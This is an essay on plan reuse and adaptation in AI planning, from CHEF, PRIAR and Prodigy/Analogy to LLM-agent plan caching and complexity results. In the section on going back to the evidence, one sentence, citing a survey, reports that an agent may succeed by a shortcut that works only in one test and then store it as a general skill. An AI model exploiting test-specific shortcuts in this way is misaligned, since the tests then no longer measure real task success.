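In two other cases, CHEF's warnings depend on causes rather than on similar ingredients. When asked for stir-fried broccoli with extra soy sauce and no meat, CHEF again predicts soggy broccoli, because it was liquid from the beef that made the broccoli soggy before. It also makes a soufflé with kirsch, a cherry liqueur, from the strawberry recipe with the extra egg white, because kirsch adds liquid too.

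### The four conditions, stage by stage

Taking CHEF's stages separately gives the following results.

| Stage | What CHEF does | Guidance | Representation | Sensitivity | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | matches the request to past failures | met | of the problem, not of any step | to kinds of failure it has met before | not met |
| Retrieval | matches goals to recipes | met | for the recipe as a whole | to goals and predicted failures | not met |
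| Modification | substitutes | met | only for steps tied to an ingredient | to a change of ingredients | not met |
| Simulation | works out effects | not met | of causes, not of purposes | to any fault its rules cover | disputed |
| Repair | reasons about causes | met | met in the strong form | met as far as its rules go | met |

Guidance is the easiest condition for a program like this to meet, because only the simulator makes no use of the goals. Its rules give the same results whatever the cook wants, and the goals matter in this step only when CHEF reads the table at the end.

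CHEF predicts "soggy" from "meat and a crisp vegetable" by applying a connection it worked out when the beef recipe failed, so this step only looks like derivation. CHEF also predicts only the obstacle, without concluding that any particular recipe would overcome it.

The repair stage is the only one that clearly meets all four conditions. CHEF has a record of how the frying step led to the soggy broccoli and what else that step was for, and it uses this record to work out which change would help. A different cause would have led to a different repair. In the soufflé, for instance, the liquid gets into the mixture before baking starts, so the cook could drain the strawberries in between. The beef gives off its liquid while the broccoli is already frying, and draining is not among the repairs for that type of failure.

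### Steps without reasons

Kambhampati and Hendler (1992), in *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse*, object to CHEF's modification stage. CHEF's recipes do not record how their steps depend on one another, and its modification rules ignore those dependencies. CHEF can therefore produce a plan that is wrong even according to the knowledge already in its recipes and rules, and only the later simulation reveals the error. In their view, CHEF relies on good retrieval and good rules to keep such plans rare.

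Hammond's own examples support them. Someone asks CHEF for a chocolate soufflé when the only soufflé recipe in its memory is for strawberry. CHEF adapts that recipe but keeps the sixth egg white, which was there only to balance the liquid from the fruit. The chocolate soufflé comes out too dry, and CHEF has to repair the recipe by removing egg white. CHEF would have avoided this if it had recorded what the sixth egg white was for.

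In another case, CHEF adapts a fish recipe to make a shrimp dish. A critic adds a step to shell the shrimp after they are marinated and before they are cooked. The simulator stops at that step because marinated shrimp are too slippery to shell.

The modifier does record the reasons for a few steps. After making duck dumplings that were too greasy, CHEF created a critic for duck that adds a step for removing the fat. When it later turned the duck dumplings into chicken dumplings, it ran the critic in reverse, which removed the step. This worked because CHEF had stored the step as something duck needs, whereas it had stored the extra egg white only as part of the recipe.

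Hammond would probably accept this description of the modifier. He argues that working out causes takes a lot of effort, so CHEF does it only after a failure and otherwise relies on having started from a recipe that worked. Bratman and colleagues similarly advise that an agent with limited time should leave most of its settled plans alone. Whether this is a good policy depends on how much harm a failure does. Kambhampati and Hendler observe that planners like CHEF were developed in domains where avoiding failures was not critical. A ruined stir-fry does little harm, but in other domains a failed plan may do a great deal, or there may be no simulator to try it on first. Even where there is one, they argue, a planner should check a changed plan against its own knowledge before running a simulation. Their own program, PRIAR, keeps the reasons for its steps so that it can do this.

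### Thinking or cooking?

Whether CHEF reasoned its way to the chicken and snow pea recipe depends on whether running its simulator counts as thinking or as cooking. CHEF predicted a problem, retrieved a recipe and substituted ingredients, and none of these steps meets the derivation condition. The simulator then worked through the recipe step by step and arrived at crisp snow peas. Nothing had gone wrong, so CHEF never used its repair stage. If running the simulator was thinking, CHEF inferred that its plan would succeed, whereas if it was cooking, CHEF found that the plan worked by trying it.

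Hammond says that CHEF's simulation stands for cooking the dish in the real world and is not "a mental running of the plan". In *Case-Based Plan Adaptation*, Muñoz-Avila and Cox also seem to place the simulator outside the planner. They class CHEF among the systems whose cases supply knowledge about the domain, in contrast to systems with a complete domain theory, which could plan without cases. The simulator's rules contain a fair amount of cooking theory, but CHEF does not consult them when it changes a recipe.

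However, a cook in a real kitchen would see only soggy broccoli and perhaps a wet pan. She would have to use her own knowledge to work out that the beef was responsible, and she might wrongly blame the soy sauce. CHEF gets the cause from the causal links that the simulator recorded. Its diagnosis is always right about the simulated world, because the same rules that made the broccoli soggy also provide the explanation. So even if running the simulator counts as cooking, the record of causes has to count as part of CHEF's own knowledge, because the program could not explain its failures without it. CHEF's successes are also little evidence of how well such a planner would do with a causal model that was slightly wrong. Hammond claims only that the recipes have passed "the test of a machine's hallucination of the world", and allows that they may not be up to human standards.

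Whether CHEF's simulated run counts as forethought depends on when it happens. Suppose someone connected CHEF to a real stove and had it simulate each recipe before lighting the gas. The same code would then be forethought, because its result would decide whether CHEF cooked the dish. Hammond's repair method would need no change, since he notes in *Explaining and Repairing Plans That Fail* (1987) that it also works on plans found to be faulty before anyone runs them. CHEF would then meet the derivation condition for the chicken and snow pea recipe as a whole, even though it had put the recipe together by matching and substitution.

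A successful simulation shows that the whole sequence of steps achieves the goals, but not that each step contributes, so it does not supply a reason for every step. CHEF looks for explanations only when something goes wrong, and Hammond admits that it can therefore overlook unneeded steps in a successful plan. For example, an unneeded instruction to chop the snow peas stayed in a recipe because they came out crisp. When somebody later asked for chicken and broccoli, CHEF started from that recipe, and the chopping step was useful again.

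## What is stored with a plan, and why it matters

CHEF's recipes do not record what each step is for. PRIAR, a planner from around 1990, records how the steps of a plan support each other. Prodigy/Analogy, which followed soon afterwards, stores the decisions behind a plan and the reasons for them. Many recent agents built on language models store their plans as plain text, often after deleting the reasons. What is stored matters because a program can recheck a reason only if it has stored that reason or can work it out again.

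### Recording what each step supplies

PRIAR stores each plan together with its causal links, like the one from the train step to the traveller's goal. Kambhampati, in *A Theory of Plan Modification*, writes a link as

(*E*, *s*, *C*, *d*),

where the effect *E* of step *s* satisfies the condition *C* of step *d*. *E* and *C* are often the same, but they need not be. For example, an action that moves block B may require B to be on something, and the fact that B is on the table satisfies that.

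Suppose that blocks A, B and C are on a table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The plan is to put B on C and then put A on B. Leaving out the more obvious conditions, such as that A is a block, the links are these:

| Condition | Supplied by | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| B is clear | starting state | putting B on C |
| C is clear | starting state | putting B on C |
| A is clear | starting state | putting A on B |
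| B is clear | starting state | putting A on B |
| B is on C | putting B on C | goal |
| A is on B | putting A on B | goal |

The starting state and the goal count as steps here, so a link can begin at one and end at the other.

PRIAR's planner starts with broad tasks, such as getting A onto B, and breaks each one into smaller tasks until only executable actions are left. For every task, large or small, PRIAR records which links begin there, which end there and which conditions must stay true while the agent carries it out. Getting A onto B, for instance, requires A and B to be clear, supplies "A is on B" to the goal, and must leave B on C. PRIAR records all this while it plans, with little extra computation.

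### Adapting the plan

An example problem has four blocks, P, Q, R and S. The goal is to stack them in that order, with P at the bottom. At the start, Q is on top of S and the other three blocks are on the table.

PRIAR begins by mapping the old plan onto the new problem. If S replaces A, R replaces B and Q replaces C, the old plan becomes "put R on Q, then put S on R". PRIAR also marks how the new problem differs: S is not clear at the start, and there is an extra goal of having Q on P.

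PRIAR then checks the links to find where these differences matter. The link that supplied "S is clear" from the starting state is broken, because Q is on S. The goal "Q is on P" has no link. PRIAR adds a task for each gap, one to clear S and one to get Q onto P, and keeps the rest of the plan.

Finally, PRIAR passes this partly finished plan to its ordinary planner, which fills in the new tasks. To clear S, the planner could put Q on the table, on R or on P. It chooses the option likely to disturb the existing links least, so it puts Q on P, which also achieves the extra goal. The finished plan is to put Q on P, R on Q, and S on R. PRIAR can insert or replace a step anywhere in an old plan, which the earlier planner STRIPS could not do with its stored action sequences.

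PRIAR also uses the links to find what it can leave out. If the new problem no longer needs some condition, the program removes the link that supplied it. It then removes any task that now supplies nothing, along with the links into that task, and repeats this back through the plan. The traveller did the same when she gave up the train and saw that she no longer needed a rail ticket. CHEF could have dropped the sixth egg white from its soufflé in the same way.

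The planner can clear a block, but some conditions, such as a block's shape, are beyond its control. If the old plan needed a pyramid and the new problem has a block in its place, adding a task will not restore the link. PRIAR has to go back to the broader task that introduced the condition and find another way to do that task.

PRIAR uses the links to choose a plan as well as to change one. Kambhampati ranks stored plans by how many of their links would break in the new problem, and by how much work each kind of break is likely to cause. An unsupported goal counts as more serious than a block that needs clearing. This ranking is another version of Leake's useful similarity.

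The ranking is only an estimate. If PRIAR mapped A, B and C onto R, Q and P instead, the old plan would become "put Q on P, then put R on Q", which is the first two steps of the solution. PRIAR ranks this mapping lower because B started on the table and Q starts on S, although Q can still be moved. Kambhampati accepts that the ranking can overestimate how much work it takes to change a plan.

### How much time PRIAR saved

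Kambhampati and Hendler ran about 80 sets of trials on blocks problems. In each, they gave PRIAR an old plan to adapt and compared its effort with that of the same planner working on the same problem from scratch. Adapting the old plan was between 1.5 and 50 times as fast. The saving in time ranged from 30 to 98 percent, with an average of 79 percent. (The introduction to Kambhampati's shorter paper gives the range as 20 to 98 percent, but its results section has 30, which fits better with a minimum speedup of 1.5.)

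The savings were largest on hard problems. A four-block problem took 4.0 seconds from scratch and 2.4 seconds starting from a three-block plan. A twelve-block problem took almost half an hour from scratch, 77 seconds from a three-block plan and 21 seconds from a ten-block plan.

These figures exclude the work of searching a large library, because the experimenters supplied the plan. They also do not show how much the links contributed, because the experiments compared reuse with planning from scratch, not with reusing the same plans without their links.

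Besides adding speed, the links allow PRIAR to guarantee, without running the changed plan, that it is correct according to the planner's own knowledge. If that knowledge is wrong, the plan may fail without PRIAR having detected a problem. Kambhampati sees his method and CHEF's as complementary, because a simulator with more knowledge than the planner can catch such errors.

PRIAR also does not record why it chose one way of achieving a condition over another. A traveller with this kind of memory would know that the train gets her to the airport by nine, but not that she chose it because taxis are expensive.

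### Keeping the decisions

In 1983 Jaime Carbonell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a way to store reasons of that kind too. He had already built a program that copied the solution to a similar problem and altered it bit by bit. That method works badly for a task like rewriting a program in another language. Someone who has recently written the sorting algorithm quicksort in Pascal can easily write it in Lisp, but not by translating it line by line, because good programs in the two languages may look very different.

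The programmer can reuse her decisions after checking whether each still makes sense. Splitting the items into smaller groups and sorting each group still does, but keeping the items in an array may not, since a list might suit Lisp better. Decisions that did not depend on the array, such as variable names, can stay.

Carbonell calls this method *derivational analogy*. The program stores its solution along with each decision it made, the alternatives it rejected, its reasons, and which decisions depended on which. For every false start, it stores why the idea looked promising and why it failed. When it reuses the record, it checks the reason for each decision and repeats the decision if the reason still holds. If it doesn't, the program checks whether something else in the new situation would justify the same decision.

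He also has an unusual test for whether two problems are similar. The program starts to analyse the new problem, and if its first few steps of reasoning match those in an old record, it retrieves that record. The program therefore does some planning from scratch before it retrieves a record.

*Derivational Analogy in PRODIGY* (Veloso and Carbonell, 1993) describes a planner that works this way. In one example, a rocket can fly from A to B but not back, and the goal is to move two objects from A to B. If the planner deals with the objects one at a time, it flies the first to B and strands the second at A. After some searching, it finds that it has to load both objects before flying. It stores a note with its decision to turn to the second object, recording that flying at that point had failed because no action brings the rocket back to A.

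Later the planner has to move four objects, with the two-object case as its guide. It checks the note before flying, finds that the reason still applies while any object remains at A, and keeps loading. If it had carried out the old plan unchanged, it would have left two objects behind. Solving the four-object problem this way took 7.75 seconds, compared with an average of 117.5 seconds from scratch. Even counting the 4.5 seconds spent solving the two-object problem, the planner was almost ten times as fast.

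In this process, which Veloso and Carbonell call replay, their planner retraces its earlier decisions instead of simply repeating the old plan. If an action is no longer possible, the planner can find another way to achieve the same subgoal, or restore the missing condition and then return to the old plan.

Some of the stored reasons are weak. If the planner had no grounds for a choice, it chose arbitrarily, which leaves little to recheck. Its explanation of a failure is only its best guess at what went wrong on that line of search. The planner also repeats a decision as long as the reasons for it hold, without looking for something better, so a traveller who planned this way might still overlook the neighbour's free lift. Veloso and Carbonell outline a version that would reconsider arbitrary choices and old dead ends, but they had not built it.

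Stored reasons improved retrieval. In one problem, a robot has to push a box into another room and open a door. When the planner compares this case with new problems, it considers the key to a locked door only if the robot took the box through that door, because otherwise the key played no part in the solution. Veloso and Carbonell compared this way of matching with one that counted every feature. In a factory scheduling domain, matching on every feature cut search by a factor of 1.5, and matching on only the relevant features cut it by a factor of 2. In the robot domain, the factors were 2 and 2.6.

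### A thousand deliveries

Veloso, in *Planning for Complex Tasks*, reports a much larger test of Prodigy/Analogy. The program had to deliver packages, using trucks within cities and aeroplanes between them. Each of the 1,000 problems had 1 to 20 goals and more than 100 facts about the starting state.

The program solved simple problems first, stored them as cases, and combined several cases to solve harder problems. Each retrieved case covered some of the goals. The program switched between cases at random when it had no better guidance, retraced the decisions that still applied, and planned the remaining parts from scratch.

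With a limit of 350 seconds per problem, Prodigy/Analogy solved all 1,000 problems, while the same planner without stored cases solved 458. On those 458 problems, the stored cases reduced the total running time by a factor of 3.6. Over all 1,000 problems the factor was 5.3. This is probably an underestimate, because it counts each problem that the unaided planner failed to solve as 350 seconds, and the planner would have needed longer, if it could have solved them at all.

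In the 458 comparisons that were possible, plans made from stored cases were shorter 211 times, the same length 168 times and longer 79 times. Veloso had feared that the random switching would make them worse. But length is a crude measure of quality, since a plan with fewer steps may use more aeroplanes.

Like the PRIAR trials, this test compared reuse with planning from scratch. It shows that a planner can benefit greatly from stored decisions, but not how much of the benefit depends on storing the reasons for them. Testing that would require giving a planner the same memories with and without the reasons for the decisions.

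### Plans stored as text

In a language-model agent, a language model decides what to do and other software carries it out. Developers of these agents often store plans to save time and money. In *A Plan Reuse Mechanism for LLM-Driven Agent*, Li, Wu and Tan (2025) found that an agent using GPT-4 took about 25 seconds to plan how to book a ticket from Hefei to Beijing. They also found that about 30 percent of requests to personal assistants resembled earlier ones.

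The AgentReuse system removes details such as dates and cities from a request and looks for a stored request of the same type with similar wording. If it finds one, it reuses that plan, substituting the new details for the old ones. Someone who wants to go from Changsha to Shanghai tomorrow gets the stored plan's seven steps, which include checking the weather, comparing flight and train prices, and looking at the user's calendar. Reusing plans cut the delay by 93 percent, and the system correctly classified requests as similar enough or not in about 95 percent of cases.

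Each step in a stored AgentReuse plan lists the earlier steps it depends on, which is part of what a causal link contains. But the plan does not record why it includes a step for checking the weather. If the user has to travel whatever the weather, the system cannot use the stored plan to work out that it should drop that step.

*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that stores plans in a more general form. In the main set-up, a large model plans what to ask, and a small model reads the relevant documents and answers. After a successful run, a set of rules filters "verbose reasoning steps" out of the log. A small model then removes names and numbers, and the system files the resulting template under a keyword for the type of task. For each new request, a small model extracts a keyword. If exactly the same keyword is in the store, a small planner adapts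 the template. Otherwise the large model makes a new plan.

One example is a question about the retailer Costco's working capital ratio, which is its current assets divided by its current liabilities. The large model's output gives a reason for retrieving each figure. The assets are what Costco can turn into cash within a year, and the liabilities are what it has to pay in that time. The stored template contains the steps of retrieving the two figures and dividing one by the other. When a user asks about another retailer, Best Buy, the small planner requests Best Buy's figures and gets a ratio of 1.19. The formula still makes it fairly clear what the figures are for, but the explanation is gone. The instructions for adapting a template even require the small planner to write "N/A" in its reasoning field.

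Zhang and colleagues compared this system with the large and small planners working without a store:

| Test | Large planner alone | With stored templates | Small planner alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (company accounts) | 91.0%, $4.03 | 85.5%, $1.86 | 54.0%, $0.21 |
| TabMWP (arithmetic with tables) | 83.0%, $3.35 | 82.0%, $2.03 | 55.5%, $0.19 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 37.6%, $69.02 | 37.0%, $16.27 | 19.4%, $3.16 |

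The templates kept most of the large planner's accuracy at a much lower cost. The large planner was GPT-4o, now an old model, so the trade-off may be different today. The result also depended on strict matching. On FinanceBench, the system found a matching template for 46 percent of requests. Accepting keywords that were only 60 percent similar raised this to 64 percent but lowered accuracy from 85.5 to 77 percent.

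Zhang and colleagues also tried storing the complete log, which includes the large model's reasons. Accuracy on FinanceBench was 72 percent, well below the result with templates. They attribute this to the small planner's difficulty with long, unfiltered logs. The result shows that storing reasons is not enough if the program that adapts the plan cannot use them. The log contained much else, so the reasons themselves may not have lowered accuracy.

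Another approach is to check a plan against rules for the actions. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) does this for a household robot in a simulator. The system retrieves stored examples, each with a task, some reasoning and a plan, and a language model uses them to write a new plan divided into subgoals. An ordinary program of about 250 lines then checks each action's preconditions. If the plan has the robot pick up a potato before opening the fridge, the checker rejects the step and gives the reason, and the model rewrites only the rest of that subgoal.

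SAGE repairs a plan in the same way when something goes wrong while the robot is carrying it out. In tests with deliberate failures, it recovered as reliably as systems that replanned everything, with 2.4 to 3.3 times fewer calls to the language model. Like PRIAR, it keeps the parts that still work and gives the planner a smaller problem. But it checks only whether each action is possible, so it does not flag an action that serves no purpose, such as opening a fridge for no reason.

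### Going back to the evidence

*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, warns that stored procedures may "abstract away the evidence that justified them". For example, an agent may succeed by a shortcut that works only in one test, then store it as a general skill.

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, came close to making the comparison missing from the older experiments. Their agents store short lessons rather than whole plans. In their system, WikiTrace, each lesson links to a summary of why an earlier run succeeded or failed and to the full record of that run. The agent is instructed to follow these links if a lesson lacks details, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

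The researchers give an example of what can go wrong without such links. In a household simulator, another memory system had stored a rule that a certain task is finished once an object is next to a lit lamp, although the run that produced the rule contradicts it. An agent that followed the rule failed a task it could do without any memory.

Over eight sets of tasks, the agent averaged 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone, and 90.2 with the same lessons and their links. The links also made memory less harmful. Of the tasks it usually solved without memory, the agent failed 6.5 percent with the lessons alone and 4.5 percent with the links added.

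Most of the improvement therefore came from the lessons. The links added 3.2 points, little more than the variation between trials, but they helped in all eight sets of tasks. The agent with the links was also instructed to use them, so the experiment tested storing and rechecking together. The agent chose to look at its old runs more often on hard tasks (44 percent of the time in the text-based simulators) than on easy ones (22 percent).

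WikiTrace stores more about why something worked than the other language-model systems do, but its explanations are less reliable than PRIAR's links. A language model writes each summary based only on what happened and whether the run succeeded, so it has to guess which actions made the difference. Lee and colleagues describe the summaries as interpretations. The agent can at least check them against the full record.

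### Stored reasons and checked reasons

None of these language-model systems records what every step is for in a form that a program can check. The systems compare as follows:

| System | What it keeps about a step's purpose | What it checks before reusing the step |
|---|---|---|
| PRIAR | what the step supplies, and to which later step | whether that support is intact and still needed |
| Prodigy/Analogy | the subgoal, the reason for the choice and failed alternatives | whether those reasons still hold |
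| AgentReuse | which earlier steps it depends on | only whether the requests are similar |
| Agentic Plan Caching | nothing separate from the template | only whether the keywords match |
| SAGE | reasoning text stored with the whole example | whether the action is possible |
| WikiTrace | a summary and record of the run behind each lesson | the evidence, if the agent decides to look |

PRIAR and Prodigy/Analogy meet the representation condition in its strong form, because they record how a step helps. But storing a reason does not by itself make a planner sensitive to it. A traveller might write in her notebook that her plan works only if trains are running, but the note won't help her on the day of a strike unless she reads it.

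When PRIAR rechecks its links, it checks whether the old plan would still achieve the goal, and it changes the plan if not. Even if every link holds and PRIAR changes nothing, it has inferred from the new starting state and its information about the actions that this plan would achieve this goal. That inference, which the passenger who simply remembered the taxi did not make, is enough for the derivation condition, even though PRIAR did not put the plan together this time.

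A check that can only accept or reject a plan is different from working out what to do. In PRIAR and Prodigy/Analogy, however, a failed check identifies what the plan lacks, and the planner then looks for an action to supply it. The more of a plan's reasons a program stores and rechecks in this way, the stronger the case that it is reasoning when it reuses the plan.

A program does not always have to store the reasons to check them. If it has rules for its actions, it can reconstruct the causal links from the finished plan, much as the traveller used the backward rule to find out what her train plan needed, so storing the links only saves work. But it would have to repeat some of the search to find out again which alternatives failed. An agent without rules for its actions can only guess at the links.

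Suppose a user asks Zhang and colleagues' system for the working capital ratio of a bank whose accounts do not list current assets separately. The first step of the template fails. The large model's original explanation described current assets as assets the company can turn into cash within a year, so the small planner could have used it to look for those. The system deleted that explanation when it made the template. The small planner may still contain enough information about accounting to work out what to look for, but then it has to supply the reason itself.

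## Whether adapting a plan is easier than making one

PRIAR and Prodigy/Analogy both contain an ordinary planner, which fills the gaps in an old plan. Their designers may have had little choice about this, because adapting plans in general is at least as hard as planning. This suggests an argument that adaptation contains means-end reasoning:

1. Any method that can adapt old plans to new problems in general can also solve any planning problem.
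2. A method that can solve any planning problem has to reason from goals to actions that would achieve them.
3. So a method that can adapt old plans in general has to reason in this way too.

In *A Domain-Independent Algorithm for Plan Adaptation*, Hanks and Weld (1995) suggested that reusing plans could avoid the exponential amount of computation needed to plan from first principles, because adapting an earlier solution is a smaller problem.

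### Keeping *k* steps

Nebel and Koehler's *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (1995) formally compares adapting a plan with making one. It describes a planning problem as ⟨*P*, *O*, *I*, *G*⟩. *P* is a finite set of conditions, *O* is a set of operators (actions with preconditions and effects), *I* is the initial state, and *G* is the goal, which lists the conditions that must be true at the end and those that must be false. The planning question is whether any sequence of operators leads from *I* to a state that satisfies *G*. Finding such a sequence is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists.

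Given a plan Δ that solves an old problem ⟨*P*, *O*, *I*, *G*⟩ and a number *k* no greater than the number of steps in Δ, the modification question is whether a new problem ⟨*P*, *O*, *I*′, *G*′⟩ has a plan that keeps at least *k* steps of Δ.

Suppose the traveller's stored plan for flying with luggage has five steps: pack a suitcase, walk to the station, buy a rail ticket, take the train, and check in the suitcase. On the morning of the strike, she packs, walks to the station, takes a taxi and checks in. Three of the old steps survive. Nebel and Koehler would write them as a *skeleton*, in which each ∗ stands for any number of new steps, including none:

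⟨∗, pack, walk, ∗, check in, ∗⟩.

The answer for *k* = 3 is yes, because the taxi fills the middle gap. For *k* = 4 it is no, because the traveller would have to keep either the train, which is not running, or the ticket, which would leave her too little money for the taxi. Nebel and Koehler also consider a stricter version that allows new steps only before or after the part the planner keeps. She could then keep only two steps, packing and walking. Checking in would count as a new step.

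### Why adapting is no easier in general

Modifying a plan is at least as hard as making one, because a method that answers every modification question also answers every planning question. Any planning problem can be turned into a modification problem by using the empty plan, which has no steps, as the old plan and setting *k* to 0. (The empty plan solves any problem whose goal is already true at the start.) The modification question is then whether the new problem has a plan that keeps at least zero steps of the old one. Every plan does, so the question is whether there is a plan.

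Planning in this form is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in this class and a computer can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

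Planning needs little memory because a state is only a list of which conditions are true. With 20 conditions there are about a million states, and a plan may have to pass through most of them, but a computer checking the plan one step at a time has to store only the current state and the number of steps so far. For modification, it also has to store which old steps it is keeping and how many of them it has reached. It has to guess which steps to keep and which to add, but a standard theorem shows that systematic trial can replace guessing without much more memory. So modification is in PSPACE too, and since it is at least as hard as planning, it is PSPACE-complete.

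One possible objection to the proof is that an empty plan gives a planner nothing to adapt. Nebel and Koehler have another argument that depends less on this. Suppose a method could quickly adapt any plan to a problem with one extra goal. A planner could then start with no goals and an empty plan, and add the goals one at a time, adapting the plan after each. A problem with 20 goals would take 20 adaptations, and if all of them were quick, planning would be quick too. So if planning is hard, some of these adaptations must also be hard, even though each adds only one goal and the planner may discard any amount of the previous plan.

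Liberatore's *On the Complexity of Case-Based Planning* treats the old plan as a hint. The planner can ignore it, so having it can't make the problem harder, but it may not make it easier either. To show this, Liberatore takes an arbitrary planning problem and adds an operator that achieves the entire goal in one step but requires one extra condition. In the old problem the condition is true, so the stored plan has a single step. In the new problem it is false, and no operator can make it true. The two problems differ in one condition of the initial state, but the stored plan is useless and the planner still has to solve the problem Liberatore started with.

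To rule out a better old plan as the answer, Liberatore changes the other operators so that none of them works while the chauffeur is on duty. The old problem then has only one plan, and it doesn't help.

### Why keeping more can be harder

Trying to keep as much of the old plan as possible, which Nebel and Koehler call *conservative* modification, can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Their proof uses a logic puzzle, but the same argument works for a dinner party. A host has cooked two versions of each of ten courses. Her old plan was to throw out all twenty dishes and then lay the table, which takes eleven steps. Now guests are coming, so she has to lay the table, serve at least one version of every course, and give every guest at least one dish they like. She can't serve anything until the table is laid.

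Planning from scratch is easy for her if the twenty dishes include something for everyone. She throws nothing away, lays the table and serves the food. Suppose instead she insists on keeping 21 of the 31 steps in the old plan. She needs one version of each course, so she has to drop ten of the steps that throw out food and keep everything else. Laying the table earlier would not help, because she would have to drop all eleven of those steps from their old place, and she can drop only ten. She must choose which version of each course to throw out so that the remaining ten dishes include something for every guest. There are 1,024 ways to choose, and each extra course doubles the number.

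This choice is *NP-complete*, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The host can quickly check whether a given set of ten dishes suits everyone, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding such a set. The problem is hard only because she wants to keep the old steps.

Adapting a plan can be as hard as making one even if the old and new problems are very similar. Nebel and Koehler add one condition to the new goal, and an operator that can achieve it only once all the other conditions are met. In the dinner example, the host might also want to call the evening a success, which she can do only after serving every course and feeding every guest. The initial states are now identical and the goals differ by one condition, but choosing the dishes is as hard as before.

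Planners that reuse plans do not usually work like this host. Nebel and Koehler point out that PRIAR uses a quick procedure to choose what to keep, whereas finding the largest part that could be kept is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as planning. They recommend conservative modification only where dropping steps causes problems of its own, such as when a colleague is already waiting at the station.

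Au, Muñoz-Avila and Nau, in *On the Complexity of Plan Adaptation by Derivational Analogy*, show that planners that retrace old decisions, such as Prodigy/Analogy, are not conservative either. In their example, two trucks each bring a package to a depot, and the first truck takes both packages to their destination. In a new problem, the second truck is missing. A conservative planner would send the first truck to fetch the other package and then resume the old plan. A planner that retraces its decisions stops at the first one that no longer applies, the decision to load the second package at the depot. It then plans the rest from scratch or looks for another case.

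Au and colleagues also calculate how much search such a planner can avoid. If it has *b* options at each decision and a solution takes *d* decisions, planning from scratch may mean exploring about *b*^*d* possibilities. If *l* of the decisions come from an old record and the planner never has to take them back, the number falls to about *b*^(*d* − *l*). With three options and ten decisions, keeping four remembered decisions reduces it from 59,049 to 729. If the planner has to take back every remembered decision, the old record doesn't reduce the search at all.

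### When matching takes longer than planning

That calculation leaves out the work of finding a suitable case. *Case-Based Merging Techniques in OAKPLAN* (2013) notes that this work can make reuse worse than ordinary planning, since a planner may search its whole library and then not use what it finds.

The planner also has to match the objects in the old problem with those in the new one. If each problem has eight blocks, there are 40,320 ways to pair them. Nebel and Koehler prove that finding the pairing with the most goals in common is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. In the blocks world, it is easy if each problem's goal is a single stack, because the planner can line up the two stacks. If the goals have several stacks, it is NP-hard again. But making a plan to build several stacks is easy if the plan doesn't have to be the shortest. A planner that looks for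 the best match may therefore take longer to choose an old plan than to make a new one.

To see how much this matters in practice, Nebel and Koehler timed two programs. One was SPA, which Hanks and Weld had built. It had to stack eight blocks, starting from plans for stacking other numbers of blocks:

| Starting positions | Result for SPA |
|---|---|
| all blocks on the table in both problems | reuse never took longer than planning from scratch |
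| some blocks already stacked in the new problem | savings became less predictable, and reuse was sometimes slower |
| some blocks already stacked in both problems | reuse was slower more often, and changing the plan could take over five times as long as making one |

These times do not show SPA at its best, because Nebel and Koehler used its general matching method, which tries every pairing, and did not use the guidance SPA offers for blocks problems.

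The other program, MRL, plans by constructing logical proofs. Reusing a plan always took longer than planning from scratch with blocks, but it was faster with email tasks. Planning and changing a plan each took about as long in both domains, so the difference came from matching. Any block can correspond to any other block, but a message can't correspond to a mailbox, so the email tasks have far fewer pairings to consider.

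PRIAR, by contrast, was faster with an old plan in every reported trial. Nebel and Koehler suggest that this was partly because PRIAR's planner slows down sharply on large problems, so reuse could save more time. They conclude that if the underlying planner is fast, matching and modifying an old plan can easily take longer than planning from scratch.

### Where adaptation is easy

Adaptation is provably easy under some restrictions. Liberatore considers stored cases that can contain any useful information of modest size, with or without a plan. With the right information, a planner can quickly tell whether a new problem has a plan, provided that the problem differs from the old one in no more than a fixed number of conditions in the initial state or goal. This works because there are few enough such problems to solve them all in advance and store the answers. With 100 conditions and at most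 two differences, for example, there are on the order of 10,000.

Relying on a library of stored plans becomes impractical if any number of conditions may differ. Liberatore proves that no library of modest size can make planning quick in general, unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is false.

De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, object that the earlier results disregard case-based planning's assumption that a stored plan either needs little change or is no help at all. They build this assumption into the problem by having the planner keep the whole stored plan and add only a limited number of "glue" steps before and after it. The steps added before it lead to the state where the old plan began.

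Limiting the number of glue steps does not by itself make the problem easy, because there may be many actions to choose from. With 1,000 actions, there are a billion sequences of three steps. The problem becomes tractable if only a few different actions are available as glue, even if the planner can repeat them, because a few actions can produce only a limited number of states and the planner can search all of them. It is also tractable if the glue actions involve few variables and each variable takes few values, since there can then be only a few such actions.

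De Haan and colleagues suggest that this could help a planner recover from a failure when scarce resources leave it few possible actions. But they admit that case-based planners usually allow any action as glue, and that the available actions tend to be numerous. If the planner may also insert new steps in the middle of the old plan, without first reaching the old starting state, the problem stays hard even when the numbers of steps, actions, variables and values are all limited together.

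### Does a hard problem require reasoning?

The first premise is true if adapting plans "in general" means handling any stored plan and any new problem. The second premise is harder to establish because it concerns what happens inside a planner. Liberatore points out that complexity theory measures the difficulty of problems, whereas case-based planning is a family of methods.

In principle, a lookup table could solve every planning problem up to a certain size without reasoning about any of them. But with 20 conditions, there are about a million initial states and 3.5 billion possible goals, since a goal can require each condition to be true, require it to be false or leave it open. The table would need nearly four quadrillion entries for a single set of operators. Liberatore's result about libraries gives reason to doubt that better storage methods could, in general, make such tables small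 and still quick to use.

A general adapter of realistic size therefore has to work out many of its answers, and to get them right it has to use information about what the operators do. Even if it simply tried one sequence after another until one reached the goal, it would be inferring from the operators' preconditions and effects that a plan would achieve the goal, which is what the derivation condition requires. The second premise is therefore plausible for any method that could run on a real computer.

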